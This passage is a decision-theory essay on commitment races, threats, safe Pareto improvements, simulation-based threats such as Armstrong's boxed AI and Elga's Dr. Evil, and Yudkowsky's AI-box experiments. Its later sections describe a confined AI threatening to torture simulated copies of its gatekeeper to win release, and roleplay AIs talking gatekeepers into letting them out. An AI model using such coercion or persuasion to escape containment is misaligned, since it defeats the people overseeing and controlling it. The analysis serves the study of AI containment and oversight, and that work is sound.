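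But suppose the stranger used the third decimal place of pi, which is 1. An agent would have to choose its policy before it knew even that digit, when it would also take many other falsehoods seriously. In Demski's account, this trade-off is unavoidable, and the easier the calculations an agent wants to be uninfluenced by, the less accurate its beliefs will be when it chooses.

The remedy also depends on the predictor having no interests of its own. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human plays against an agent that can simulate him completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing.

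The human cannot simulate the agent, but he knows that it will find out what he writes and respond with the number that is best for itself. He can therefore write 9, leaving the agent to write 1. If the agent instead commits to always writing 5, and the human knows this, his best answer is also 5. But if he has already written 9 because he expected the agent to write 1, both get nothing. Each side therefore has a reason to fix its number before learning about the other.

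### The commitment race

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) is about agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any threat that is firm enough. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

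Chicken is the standard example. The payoffs below list yours first.

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| You go straight | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each driver can throw her steering wheel out of the window, after which she can only go straight. A driver who sees this in time will swerve, since 0 is better than −10. Suppose that if neither throws her wheel out, they have time to reach an agreement and get 2 each. But a driver sees a thrown wheel only after a short delay. Let x be the chance that the other driver has thrown his wheel out but you can't see it yet. Throwing yours out now is worth 5(1 − x) − 10x, and waiting is worth 2(1 − x). Throwing is better when x is below 3/13, or about 23%.

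If both drivers reason like this, there is an equilibrium in which each throws the wheel out 23% of the time. They crash in about one game in 19, and each gets 1.54 on average, compared with 2 if the wheels couldn't be removed. A driver does even worse if everyone expects her to look first, because the other driver will always throw his wheel out and she will get 0.

Each agent learns about the other over time and makes choices along the way. Kokotajlo's "first" refers to how much an agent has learned when it commits, not to clock time. An agent that commits before it has a model of its counterpart can't be pressured by what the counterpart has done, so the advantage of committing early comes from ignorance. The same ignorance prevents the agent from avoiding a collision, because it doesn't know that one is coming.

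His more worrying example involves two AI systems that both want to be fair. Each thinks for a while, then rewrites itself to punish bullies, by which it means anyone who demands more than a fair share. They discover only when they meet that they have different theories of fairness.

This can happen between reasonable parties, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first system can gain up to 5 from a deal without reducing the second's gain of 10. Each further unit for the first reduces the second's gain by 2. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives 5 to the first and 10 to the second. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, which here is 6.67 each. If the first system adopted Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second adopted Nash, the first would insist on 6.67 and the second on 10. No deal provides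 both amounts, and each system has committed itself to fight.

Kokotajlo argues that even very capable systems may not avoid this problem, because they have a motive to commit before they have thought it through, and so may not be especially wise when they do. He also expects software to bind itself more easily than people, who can seldom commit themselves for life at will. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify more thought.

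*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent should not simulate its counterpart until it has committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the full proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster. Refusing to look protects an agent from giving way to someone who committed earlier. But if both agents refuse to look, they can make incompatible commitments, which is how two drivers in a game of Chicken crash.

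### Why check a commitment you would rather not know about?

If a threatener's commitment works only on people who know about it, a victim seems to have a reason to stay ignorant. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, raised this puzzle in a discussion of threats by a boxed AI. He asked why anyone would bother to verify an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent had been unable to commit.

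In the threat game, the victim loses 10 if she pays and 100 if the threat is carried out. Suppose threateners who have bound themselves always follow through, the rest are bluffing, and she thinks 5% are bound. Once she has been threatened, she is clearly better off checking whether the threatener is bound, because she expects to lose 0.5 if she checks and pays only bound threateners, and 5 if she refuses without checking.

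As a policy, checking may be much worse. A threatener who expects her to check has a good reason to bind itself, because she will pay when she sees the proof. If everyone who threatens her binds itself, she loses 10 every time. Checking is the better policy only if fewer than half of them bind themselves.

One reply to Dai is that the threatener may also have bound itself to punish anyone who refuses to look. This would give the victim a reason to look if she believed it, but it is a second commitment that she has not verified either. Dai asked how the victim is supposed to have arrived at this belief rather than its opposite. The threatener could bind itself to punish people who doubt the second commitment, but then she would need a reason to believe in the third.

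The reply works only if the victim already has some evidence that she did not choose to collect. Suppose she has heard that three of the last ten people who refused to look were harmed. With a 30% chance of harm, her expected loss from refusing without looking is 30, so she would do better to pay the 10 without looking. Checking first and paying only if the threatener is bound would reduce her expected loss to 3. Even a crude, partial model of the threatener is therefore enough to make her look.

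Staying ignorant mainly protects someone who controls what she learns. She can leave a letter unopened or decline to read a program, but she can't unlearn what happened to her neighbours. A threatener who wants victims to check has a strong reason to make sure they hear about it.

### The rule of ignoring all threats

Many people who discuss these problems think the answer is simply to ignore all threats and accept only offers that benefit both sides. If others know about this rule, they have no reason to threaten anyone who follows it.

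A threatener can adopt the mirror image of this rule by ignoring all refusals. It threatens people whether or not they have bound themselves to refuse, and it always follows through. If people know that a threatener follows this rule, they have no reason to refuse it. The payoffs in the table are invented, with the victim's listed first. When neither side is bound, they haggle and the victim pays 5. When both are bound, she suffers the harm and the threatener loses 30 by carrying it out.

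| | Threatener open to persuasion | Threatener bound to ignore refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Victim open to persuasion | −5, 5 | −10, 10 |
| Victim bound to ignore threats | 0, 0 | −100, −30 |

This is Chicken again, with two equilibria. In one, the victim is committed to refusing and nobody threatens her. In the other, the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat and she pays. Either party can argue equally well that "If I am firm, you will adapt", so the argument can't show that either will prevail.

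A victim who follows a policy-based theory would say she doesn't need to have committed first, since she acts as if she were already bound. But the threatener may follow the same theory and act as if it were bound too. If each therefore disregards what it knows of the other's commitment, they are back to choosing without knowledge of each other.

The payoffs and beliefs of the two sides can still favour one of them. In this example, the victim does better by binding herself only if she thinks the chance of meeting a bound threatener is below 5.3%. The threatener does better by binding itself if the chance that she is bound is below 14.3%. It can accept a greater risk of a clash because it would lose 30 and she would lose 100. If an attack hurt the threatener more or the victim less, the advantage could pass to her. A victim who has seen threateners leave known refusers alone has good reason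 to refuse, but that reason comes from what she has observed rather than from the logic of refusal.

### Making a clash less likely

An agent can commit to not giving way merely because the other side has committed, but still revise its policy if it discovers a consideration it had overlooked and that its earlier self would have wanted to take into account. This could have saved the two fair-minded AI systems if the only problem was that neither had thought of the other's theory of fairness.

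It does not help two drivers who have each considered every argument and wrongly expected the other to swerve. A new consideration may also be hard to tell from pressure. A counterpart who wants the pressure of "I have bound myself to that division" to work will present it as a consideration, such as "There is another reasonable way to divide this."

A related proposal would require a delay between announcing a commitment and being bound by it. When the delay ends, each side can confirm or withdraw, depending on what the others have decided. Two drivers who have both announced that they will go straight would learn of the conflict before either was bound. They would still have to settle who withdraws, and that could start a new race.

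Refusing with a set probability limits the damage in a different way. Suppose you think an equal split of 100 is fair, and your counterpart demands 60. You accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so it expects slightly less than 50. If it demands 90, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/9, and it again expects slightly less than 50, so it gains nothing by demanding more than half. But if it honestly believes that 60 is fair, you will fight only about one time in six, rather than every time, as you would if you always refused.

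This can work against threats too. If the threatener gains 10 from a payment and loses 30 after a refusal, a victim who refuses 26% of the time makes threats unprofitable, so a threatener that responds to her policy leaves her alone. If the threatener threatens regardless, her expected loss is 33.4, compared with 100 if she always refuses and 10 if she always pays.

The counterpart has to know the probability of refusal before it settles on its own demand, though, and it can't learn that from a single refusal. If both sides choose without knowing the other's policy, a calibrated refusal makes clashes less frequent but gives the counterpart no reason to ask for less.

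### Making a clash less costly

The two sides can agree to make a clash less harmful instead of preventing it. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that does this no matter how they would have bargained otherwise. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the first version in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post a year later.

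DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may have locked in the demand before either finds out. With a safe improvement, they would still demand 60% each, but the failure would do less damage. They might agree to simulate the war instead of fighting it, and honour the result. Or a system might design its successor to care slightly more about some otherwise unimportant goal than about its real one. Threats would then target the unimportant goal, and carrying them out would do little real harm.

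Such arrangements are hard to prove to the other side, because showing that a representative has an altered goal requires a good view of how it makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for safe improvements that rest only on promises about conduct. Anyone can check these afterwards by watching what the players do, without seeing how they make decisions. Courts or the fear of losing a reputation can enforce such promises.

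In their main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim either the disputed part or the whole seaway, and can either send its navy or make an announcement. Claiming the whole seaway provokes international outrage if the other country doesn't do the same, so both would claim only the disputed part. That leaves a game of Chicken with the same payoffs as the one above, where sending the navy corresponds to going straight.

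If each country expects to win and get 5, they can't agree on a settlement, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. They can instead promise to let a "token game" decide. They first agree on a lottery over real actions for each possible result of the game. Then each privately writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together.

| What the papers say | Payoffs without the agreement | Expected payoffs with it |
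|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One "navy", one "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The agreement can offer more because the countries can now coordinate on which of them claims the whole seaway. Control is worth 8 to the country that gets it and −1 to the other. A lottery that gives one country a two-in-three chance of control, and the other a one-in-three chance, yields expected payoffs of 5 and 2 respectively.

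Every payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the original plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but its own formula gives −4, which the countries could produce with an even chance of war or joint control.) Because this only changes the scale, a country does better to choose the navy when it thinks the other is more than 77% likely to choose an announcement, with or without the agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the countries will write down whatever they would otherwise have done. If so, at least one country gains and neither loses in every case, and the countries don't have to predict which case will occur.

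The method cannot improve ordinary Chicken. When one driver gets 5 and the other gets 0, no lottery over the available outcomes makes either better off without hurting the other. Each driver's 5 and 0 therefore cannot change, and a change of scale that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in any two-player game, if the likely outcomes include two like these, no improvement of this kind is possible, except in simple cases where every new outcome is at least as good as every old one.

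If the drivers could credibly reveal what they would have done, they could promise to swerve whenever both would have gone straight. The paper shows that such joint promises can improve any game in which some likely result is wasteful. But they are much harder to trust, because others cannot observe what someone would have done.

The same problem gives an agent a reason to turn down an improvement, because a softer crash may make the other driver bolder. Suppose the drivers pad their cars so that a crash costs each of them 1 instead of 10. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each now goes straight 75% of the time, up from 23%. Crashes become so common that the padding lowers each driver's expected payoff from 1.54 to 0.5.

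In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study when agents would nevertheless accept such an arrangement. According to the summary in DiGiovanni's agenda, one condition is that each side makes the same demands as it would if the other had declined to take part. If that holds, along with some assumptions about how an agent expects non-participants to behave, nobody ends up worse off than if they had conceded everything the other side demanded.

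But the agents in that model can verify exactly how each other's commitments would have changed in response to different commitments, and a partial model of the other party provides far less information. DiGiovanni lists the need for such verification as an open problem. Surrogate goals might avoid it, since a counterpart would have to verify only the changed goal. However, they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, so an agent that rushes to commit to its demand may lose the chance to make a conflict less harmful.

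## Should you give in if you might be a simulation made by the threatener?

The victims of the threats discussed so far knew who they were. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, described a threat that depends on the victim not knowing whether he is a simulation. A gatekeeper is talking through a text terminal to a confined AI, which he can release or switch off. The AI warns him that if he doesn't release it, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. When this doesn't persuade him, it adds that it will start every copy in the situation he was in five minutes ago, give it his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that refuse to release it. Then it asks how sure he is that he isn't one of the copies.

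This is a simulation-based threat, in which the threatener says it will harm simulated copies of the victim and often suggests that he may be one of them. The AI can't hurt the original gatekeeper while it remains in its box, so he has reason to fear for himself only if he may be a copy. Neal's participant had the same self-locating uncertainty, because she couldn't tell whether she was real or the predictor's simulation, but nobody was threatening her. The gatekeeper has to work out how likely he is to be a copy and then whether that gives him a reason to yield.

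### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga's 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a similar threat made by humans. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force writes that it has created a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of his base, and that it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages. But he doesn't care about duplicates, and the Force can't reach the moon, so he can carry on if he is certain that he is Dr. Evil.

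Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't stay certain that he is the original. He compares Dr. Evil to O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of a car. O'Leary knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier awakening, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so he can't work out the time from his memory. Similarly, Dr. Evil can't use his memories of growing up as a young villain to work out whether he is the original, because the duplicate has them too.

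Under Elga's principle of indifference, a person should give equal credence to any two predicaments that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike. A predicament specifies everything about the world, as well as who one is and what time it is. Dr. Evil should therefore think it 50% likely that he is the duplicate. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, since his plans aren't worth that much risk of torture.

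The principle covers only predicaments in the same possible world. Without this limit, you would have to consider it equally likely that you are who you seem to be and that you are a brain in a vat in some other possible world. Elga calls this absurd, because he thinks you can reasonably give very little credence to the idea that your senses have deceived you about nearly everything. Dr. Evil's doubt is different because he already believes that the duplicate exists and is unsure only which of the two he is.

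Elga admits that he isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with brains in vats, each having the same experiences as him and facing torture if it surrendered. With 300 of them, he would be 99% confident that he was one of his own brains, and he would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates and Dr. Evil with millions, so the fate of the Earth would depend on a "brain race". *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post, links his argument to a proposal for deterring AIs by similar means. It also includes a guess, described there as untestable, that Elga himself would not give in.

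### Is the copy as likely as the original?

Elga tries to derive equal credence from the following case. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. When Al wakes, he doesn't know whether he is Al or the duplicate, or how the coin landed.

If Al learns that he is Al, he should still think heads is 10% likely. Elga claims that he should also think so if he learns instead that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. In the first case, the possibilities are "Al and heads" and "Al and tails". In the second, they are "Al and heads" and "duplicate and tails". If heads is 10% likely in both cases, then "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" must be equally likely.

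To defend the second 10%, Elga supposes that the researchers let only one of the two wake, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Somebody would wake up feeling like Al either way, so Elga thinks waking gives this person no evidence about the coin.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this assumes what Elga is trying to prove. Suppose Al started out 90% confident that he was Al. "Al and heads" (0.9 × 0.1) and "duplicate and tails" (0.1 × 0.9) then each have a probability of 0.09, so on waking he should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he already thought the two identities equally likely. Elga told them by email that the step could be treated as a premise that is appealing even without a defence, but they don't find it appealing. They still consider equal credence a reasonable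 default when nothing favours either identity, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), the philosopher Brian Weatherson rejects even the default of assigning equal probabilities to being the original and being a duplicate. He distinguishes risk, where a person has good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where nobody does. A roulette player faces risk, while the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain. Whether one is the original or a duplicate seems to him a matter of uncertainty. A person can treat the two possibilities alike by giving each the same range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8, without settling on 0.5.

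On this view, Al no longer has a definite probability for the coin toss once he wakes. Weatherson compares him to Jane, who knows that Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. She hears from the party next door that Mack has won, so the die must have landed on the winning horse's number. Since she knows nothing about horses, she no longer has good reason to put the chance of a two at one in six.

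Weatherson also shows that if there are infinitely many duplicates, indifference requires each one to give a probability of zero to every serial number it might have, while being certain that it has one of them. He regards this as good evidence against the principle, though not a refutation.

For Dr. Evil, the dispute matters most when torture and surrender are about equally bad. Let T be how bad torture would be for him and L how bad surrendering would be. With equal credences, he should surrender if T is greater than L. With a range from 0.2 to 0.8, surrendering is clearly better if T is more than four times L and clearly worse if T is less than a quarter of L. In between, he has no clear answer. But Weatherson allows ranges as wide as 0 to 1, and someone with that range has no clear answer however bad the torture is.

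### When the threatener may be bluffing

Unlike Dr. Evil, the gatekeeper can't take for granted that a duplicate of him exists, because an AI that has never simulated anybody can make the same threat. Suppose he thinks there is a probability c that the AI has made N perfect copies of him, and that otherwise it has made none. How likely is he to be a copy?

One method applies indifference within each possible world and leaves the probabilities of the worlds alone. If the AI made the copies, he is one of N + 1 people who feel exactly alike, so his chance of being a copy is N/(N + 1). If it made none, he is the original. His overall credence is

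cN / (N + 1),

which can never exceed c.

The other method also weights each world by the number of people in it who could be him. The world with copies has a weight of c × (N + 1), and the world without them has a weight of 1 − c. His credence in being a copy is then

cN / (c(N + 1) + 1 − c), which simplifies to cN / (cN + 1).

With c at one in a million, the two methods give these answers:

| Copies (N) | Indifference within each world | Worlds weighted by number of observers |
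|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 999 in 1,000 |

Elga's principle supports the step that both methods share, which is to assign a credence of N/(N + 1) to being a copy, given that you are in the world with copies. It doesn't determine how to divide credence between the two worlds. The story about Al doesn't help with that division, because the same number of people wake up whichever way the coin lands.

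The first method adds the assumption that c is the gatekeeper's all-things-considered credence that the copies exist, so the number of people who would share his situation is no evidence for the copies. The second uses the self-indication assumption, which treats the fact that he is in this situation as evidence for worlds where more people are in it. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and make her forget the first awakening. Elga's own answer to that problem agrees with the second method.

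The second formula also follows if the gatekeeper takes c to be the chance that the AI made copies *given that he is the original*. By indifference, he is as likely to be any particular copy as to be the original in the world with copies. So for every unit of credence in being the original, he has c units in being each copy, or cN in total. Weatherson makes the same kind of assumption in a puzzle about Odysseus, though only to explore where indifference leads. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus on a six. On any other number he releases him, makes two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and rolls again for both, doubling the group each time. Going by the die, each Odysseus has a one in six chance of torture. But however many rolls it takes to get a six, Dr. Evil tortures more than half of all the Odysseuses he has met, so counting people seems to give the same man a higher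 chance.

Both methods have odd consequences for the gatekeeper. Under the second, the AI can make him nearly certain that he is a copy just by naming a larger number, unless c falls as N rises. It probably should fall, since each copy needs computing power. If ten times as many copies are a tenth as likely, cN stays the same, and naming the larger number doesn't make him more confident that he is a copy.

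The first method is immune to boasting, but it seems to let him learn too much about the AI's abilities from finding out that he is the original. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI has made a million copies of him, and then gets proof that he is the original. He must cut his credence that the copies exist to about one in a million.

With either method, he needs an estimate of c. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, say that detailed emulations of the human brain may not be feasible for decades, if ever. Researchers had only recently begun to simulate the whole nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons, imperfectly and for a few kinds of behaviour. A supercomputer had run a model of the human cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, but 600 times slower than real time. Bradley and Saad warn against reading too much into these examples, because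 AI could speed up the research. The examples are strong evidence against a threat from a present-day system, but weaker evidence against one from the far more capable AI that Armstrong imagined.

### What a copy made from a conversation would lack

The formulas assume perfect copies. Armstrong's AI has communicated with the gatekeeper only through a terminal, so it may have little to build them from except what he typed. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were not good predictors of individuals, even though they were built from hundreds of answers. A copy made from a conversation would lack whatever the gatekeeper never mentioned, such as his sister's face or the ache in his knee.

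Whether the copy could notice the gaps in its memory depends on how the AI handles them. If the AI leaves them empty, a copy that tries to picture its sister will fail, so a gatekeeper who can picture his sister knows he isn't that sort of copy. If the AI invents a sister, the copy will remember her vividly and have no way to check the memory. The AI might also alter the copy's judgement so that gaps don't bother it, much as people accept absurdities in dreams. Feeling that your memories are complete is therefore weak evidence that you are real.

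But a copy with an invented sister doesn't share the gatekeeper's experiences, because the gatekeeper remembers a different sister. Under indifference, he should count only the copies whose experiences match his own. If a share h of the copies match, hN replaces N in both formulas. If N is a million, c is one in a million and h is 1%, the second formula gives about 1% instead of 50%. The first still gives about one in a million, and it falls noticeably only when the expected number of matching copies is small. If the AI had to guess a lifetime of memories, h would be practically zero.

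"Matching" has no sharp boundary. Weatherson imagines a thousand Dakotas, one original and 999 duplicates, in rooms whose colours change so gradually that nobody can tell any room from the next. If each Dakota must think she is equally likely to be herself or her neighbour, a Dakota who can see green walls will end up thinking she may well be the one in the red room. He suggests that Elga could avoid this by treating two predicaments as alike only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same set of predicaments. A gatekeeper with a million slightly different copies would need a similar rule.

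The gatekeeper might instead worry that the AI invented him. The real gatekeeper could be a quite different person, and the sister he remembers could be made up too. Indifference doesn't apply to this worry, because he doesn't already believe in a world that contains both a real person and a copy with his experiences. The worry is closer to the ordinary sceptical idea that he is wrong about nearly everything, and Elga would let him give that idea very little credence. Elga assumes that Dr. Evil knows of a technology for duplicating people but none for fabricating memories. Fabricated memories would also undermine the threat, since the gatekeeper's reasons for believing in a powerful boxed AI come from those same memories.

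One variant of the threat requires no copies of the gatekeeper, and so no brain scan. The AI says that if he refuses, it will create millions of thinking beings who may be only roughly like him, put each through a conversation like this one, and torture them all whatever they answer. These beings exist only if the person outside refused. If the gatekeeper refuses, he learns that the person outside refused, whether or not he is that person, and that he is almost certainly one of the beings to be tortured. If he yields, he may be the person outside, and the AI may never have made the others. The threat works on a gatekeeper who counts it in favor of a choice that making it would be good news about his situation.

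How good the news would be depends on how he weighs worlds with different numbers of observers. Suppose that half of all such people yield, that their answers are independent, and that the AI would create a million beings. If he thinks he is equally likely to be any observer within a given world, but gives no extra weight to worlds with more observers, yielding lowers his credence that he is one of the created beings from nearly 1 to about 1/3. If he weights worlds by their number of observers, that credence stays above 99.999% whether or not he yields, so yielding does him hardly any good, even as news. Under both methods, he has to take seriously the possibility that he is an invented character.

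### What each choice can bring about

A simulated copy of the gatekeeper can't release the AI, and its answer determines only how the AI treats it. The AI wants the original gatekeeper to release it, but it can't torture him. Yielding therefore helps the gatekeeper only if he is a copy, in which case it doesn't free the AI.

He may also pity the copies and want to spare them, but that gives him little reason to release the AI. If it runs the copies before the real conversation, it has already tortured or spared them by the time the original answers, and nothing he does will change that. (Fitting a thousand subjective years into five minutes would require the simulation to run about 105 million times faster than real time.) If the copies run in step with him or start after he refuses, he can switch off the machine and cut their torture short.

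This objection doesn't help someone who fears he is a copy. Any torture he suffers will come after he refuses, and he can't reach the real switch. Dr. Evil is in a similar position, since nothing his duplicate does on the replica of the moon base can stop the Force.

The AI also needs a reason to make the threat. Like most threateners, it gains nothing by carrying out a threat after a refusal. The threat is frightening because the AI can copy him, but the same ability lets the AI threaten a copy first and see whether the threat would fail.

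His own policy therefore affects how seriously he should take the threat. Suppose he starts out thinking it 10% likely that the AI can copy him. An AI that can't copy him would bluff half the time. One that can would always threaten a person who yields, but would threaten a refuser only 1% of the time, by mistake. Receiving the threat should then raise his estimate that the AI can copy him to about 18% if he is a yielder, but lower it to about 0.2% if he is a refuser.

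That calculation assumes that the AI can learn his policy without threatening a copy of him first. If it does threaten a copy first, at least one copy of a refuser hears the threat even though the original never does, so a refuser who hears it may be that copy. If he is, his refusal does some good, because it leads the AI to leave the original alone. The AI would gain nothing by torturing the copy afterwards, but it may have committed itself to doing so.

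### What the decision theories advise

Let q be the gatekeeper's credence that he is a copy, T the harm of being tortured, and L the harm of releasing the AI. Suppose he thinks L is five times T, and that there is a one in 100,000 chance that the AI has made a million copies of him. Then q is about one in 100,000 by the first formula and 91% by the second.

| How he decides | If q is 1 in 100,000 | If q is 91% |
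|---|---|---|
| CDT, if a copy's answer affects only that copy | Refuse | Release |
| CDT, if a copy's refusal keeps the AI from threatening the original | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT, if he minds only his own torture | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT, if he minds every copy's torture as much as his own | Release | Release |
| Policy-based theories, if the AI responds to his policy | Refuse | Refuse |

A follower of CDT weighs escaping torture if he is a copy against releasing the AI if he is the original. He should yield if q × T > (1 − q) × L, which here means q must be above 5/6. But if the AI is using the copies to find out whether the threat would work, and his answer decides the matter, a copy that yields also helps release the AI. Yielding then loses him L whether he is a copy or the original, so he should yield only if q × T > L, which is never true with these stakes.

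For a follower of EDT, yielding is evidence that the original has yielded too, so he compares L with q × T and refuses. If he minds the copies' suffering as much as his own, refusing is much worse news. Even at the lower credence of one in 100,000, a million copies means an average of ten tortured, which is worse than a release he values at five. This holds even if the torture may already be over. As with any threat that has already arrived, EDT gives no weight to the benefit of being the kind of person the AI would have left alone.

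A follower of the policy-based theories does count that, and he chooses for the original and every perfect copy at once. If his policy were to yield, he would release the AI even when it was bluffing. Refusing would do no harm if the AI was bluffing, or if it could make the copies but foresaw his refusal and made no threat. It would do harm only if the AI could carry out the threat and would do so whatever his policy. If he minds every copy's torture as much as his own, refusing is still the better policy in this example as long as fewer than half of the AIs able to make the copies would carry out the threat regardless.

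Release would probably do more harm than the example assumes. With the second formula, q / (1 − q) equals cN, so a CDT gatekeeper whose answer as a copy would affect only himself should yield when cN is greater than L/T. The first formula gives the same condition for the EDT gatekeeper who cares about every copy. If release would be a billion times as bad as one man's torture, both should refuse unless cN, the expected number of copies, is more than a billion.

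## Should a gatekeeper who cannot model the AI keep a rule never to release it?

A gatekeeper who tries to work out whether he is a copy has to do so while talking to the AI that is threatening him, and he can't look inside it to check what it says. He could instead adopt a rule beforehand never to release the AI, whatever it tells him. The rule might discourage the AI from making threats, provided it can predict him to some extent. It might also stop him from acting on arguments he can't judge, even if the AI can't predict him. Neither benefit is worth much if he drops the rule under pressure, and a few people have tested whether they would keep such a rule.

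### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a very intelligent AI would be safe on an isolated computer, because its keepers could always refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI over a private text chat. The other person would play the gatekeeper for at least two hours and collect $10 if he hadn't released the AI by the end. Nathan Russell played in March and David McFadzean in July, when the sum was $20, and both let the AI out.

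After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules. The AI player can't offer anything outside the game, such as money, and can't win by a trick, because the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but he may resist by any means, including dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper claims to run. If the gatekeeper says he is reading the source code, the AI player tells him what he sees, on the assumption that such an advanced system could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. The gatekeeper therefore has no reliable knowledge of the AI, and only his resolve keeps him from releasing it.

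Yudkowsky later played three more games with people who offered thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, so gatekeepers released him in three of his five games. Other people have played since, with wins on both sides. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper gave in, and *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* says the AI player seems to win about half the time.

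This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal". Even if his opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, three wins in five would fit any long-run success rate from about 15% to 95%. They weren't, because at first he played only people who recommended boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine what would change their minds. Both players also promise to reveal only the outcome, unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading a conversation and deciding that they would have held out, but the secrecy also prevents anyone else from finding out why a gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper may have released the AI to draw attention to a real danger, for instance, and would not have that reason when guarding a real AI.

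A gatekeeper in the game has less reason to hold out than a real one, since giving in loses him a little money and endangers nobody, but the AI player is only human and has only a few hours. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that the gatekeepers were also unusually easy opponents. Prison guards seldom free prisoners, even cleverer ones, whereas the people who play this game have often thought a lot about strange scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds. One reader objected that a guard who frees a prisoner is almost certain to suffer for it, and that most prisoners have little to offer him. Another replied that someone who released a real AI might be in trouble too, but the AI player can set up the story so that this doesn't happen.

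The games do count against the claim that nobody who had firmly resolved to refuse could ever be talked out of it. For a real gatekeeper, even rare lapses matter. If he gives way in 1% of conversations, there is a 63% chance that he will have released the AI by the end of the hundredth. An outside device would be safer. If three people had to turn keys together, and each gave way independently 1% of the time, only one conversation in a million would lead to a release. (They would be less independent than that if all three heard the same argument.)

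### Why a reset might prevent the threat

When Armstrong described an AI that threatens to torture copies of its gatekeeper, Yudkowsky replied that he would never find himself in that situation, because he always presses the reset button in situations like it. He meant that an AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows the threat would fail, and so has no reason to make it or carry it out. His argument doesn't depend on resetting the AI in time to save the copies, since it might already have tortured them.

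The reply suggests that either the AI can simulate the gatekeeper, and so knows the threat will fail, or it can't, and so he isn't its simulation. He can press the button without finding out which is true.

The prospect of a reset also deters the AI more than the prospect of a simple refusal. Suppose release is worth 1 to the AI, and it has a probability v of getting out some other way if it stays in the box. Let y be the probability that the gatekeeper yields. If he would otherwise just refuse, a threat is worth y + (1 − y) × v, which is never less than v, so the AI may as well try. If he would otherwise press reset, the threat is worth only y, and the AI does better to keep quiet unless y is greater than v. An AI with a 20% chance of escaping later should threaten only a gatekeeper it thinks is more than 20% likely to yield. But a reset won't deter an AI that expects its owners to switch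 it off tomorrow anyway, because it has nothing to lose.

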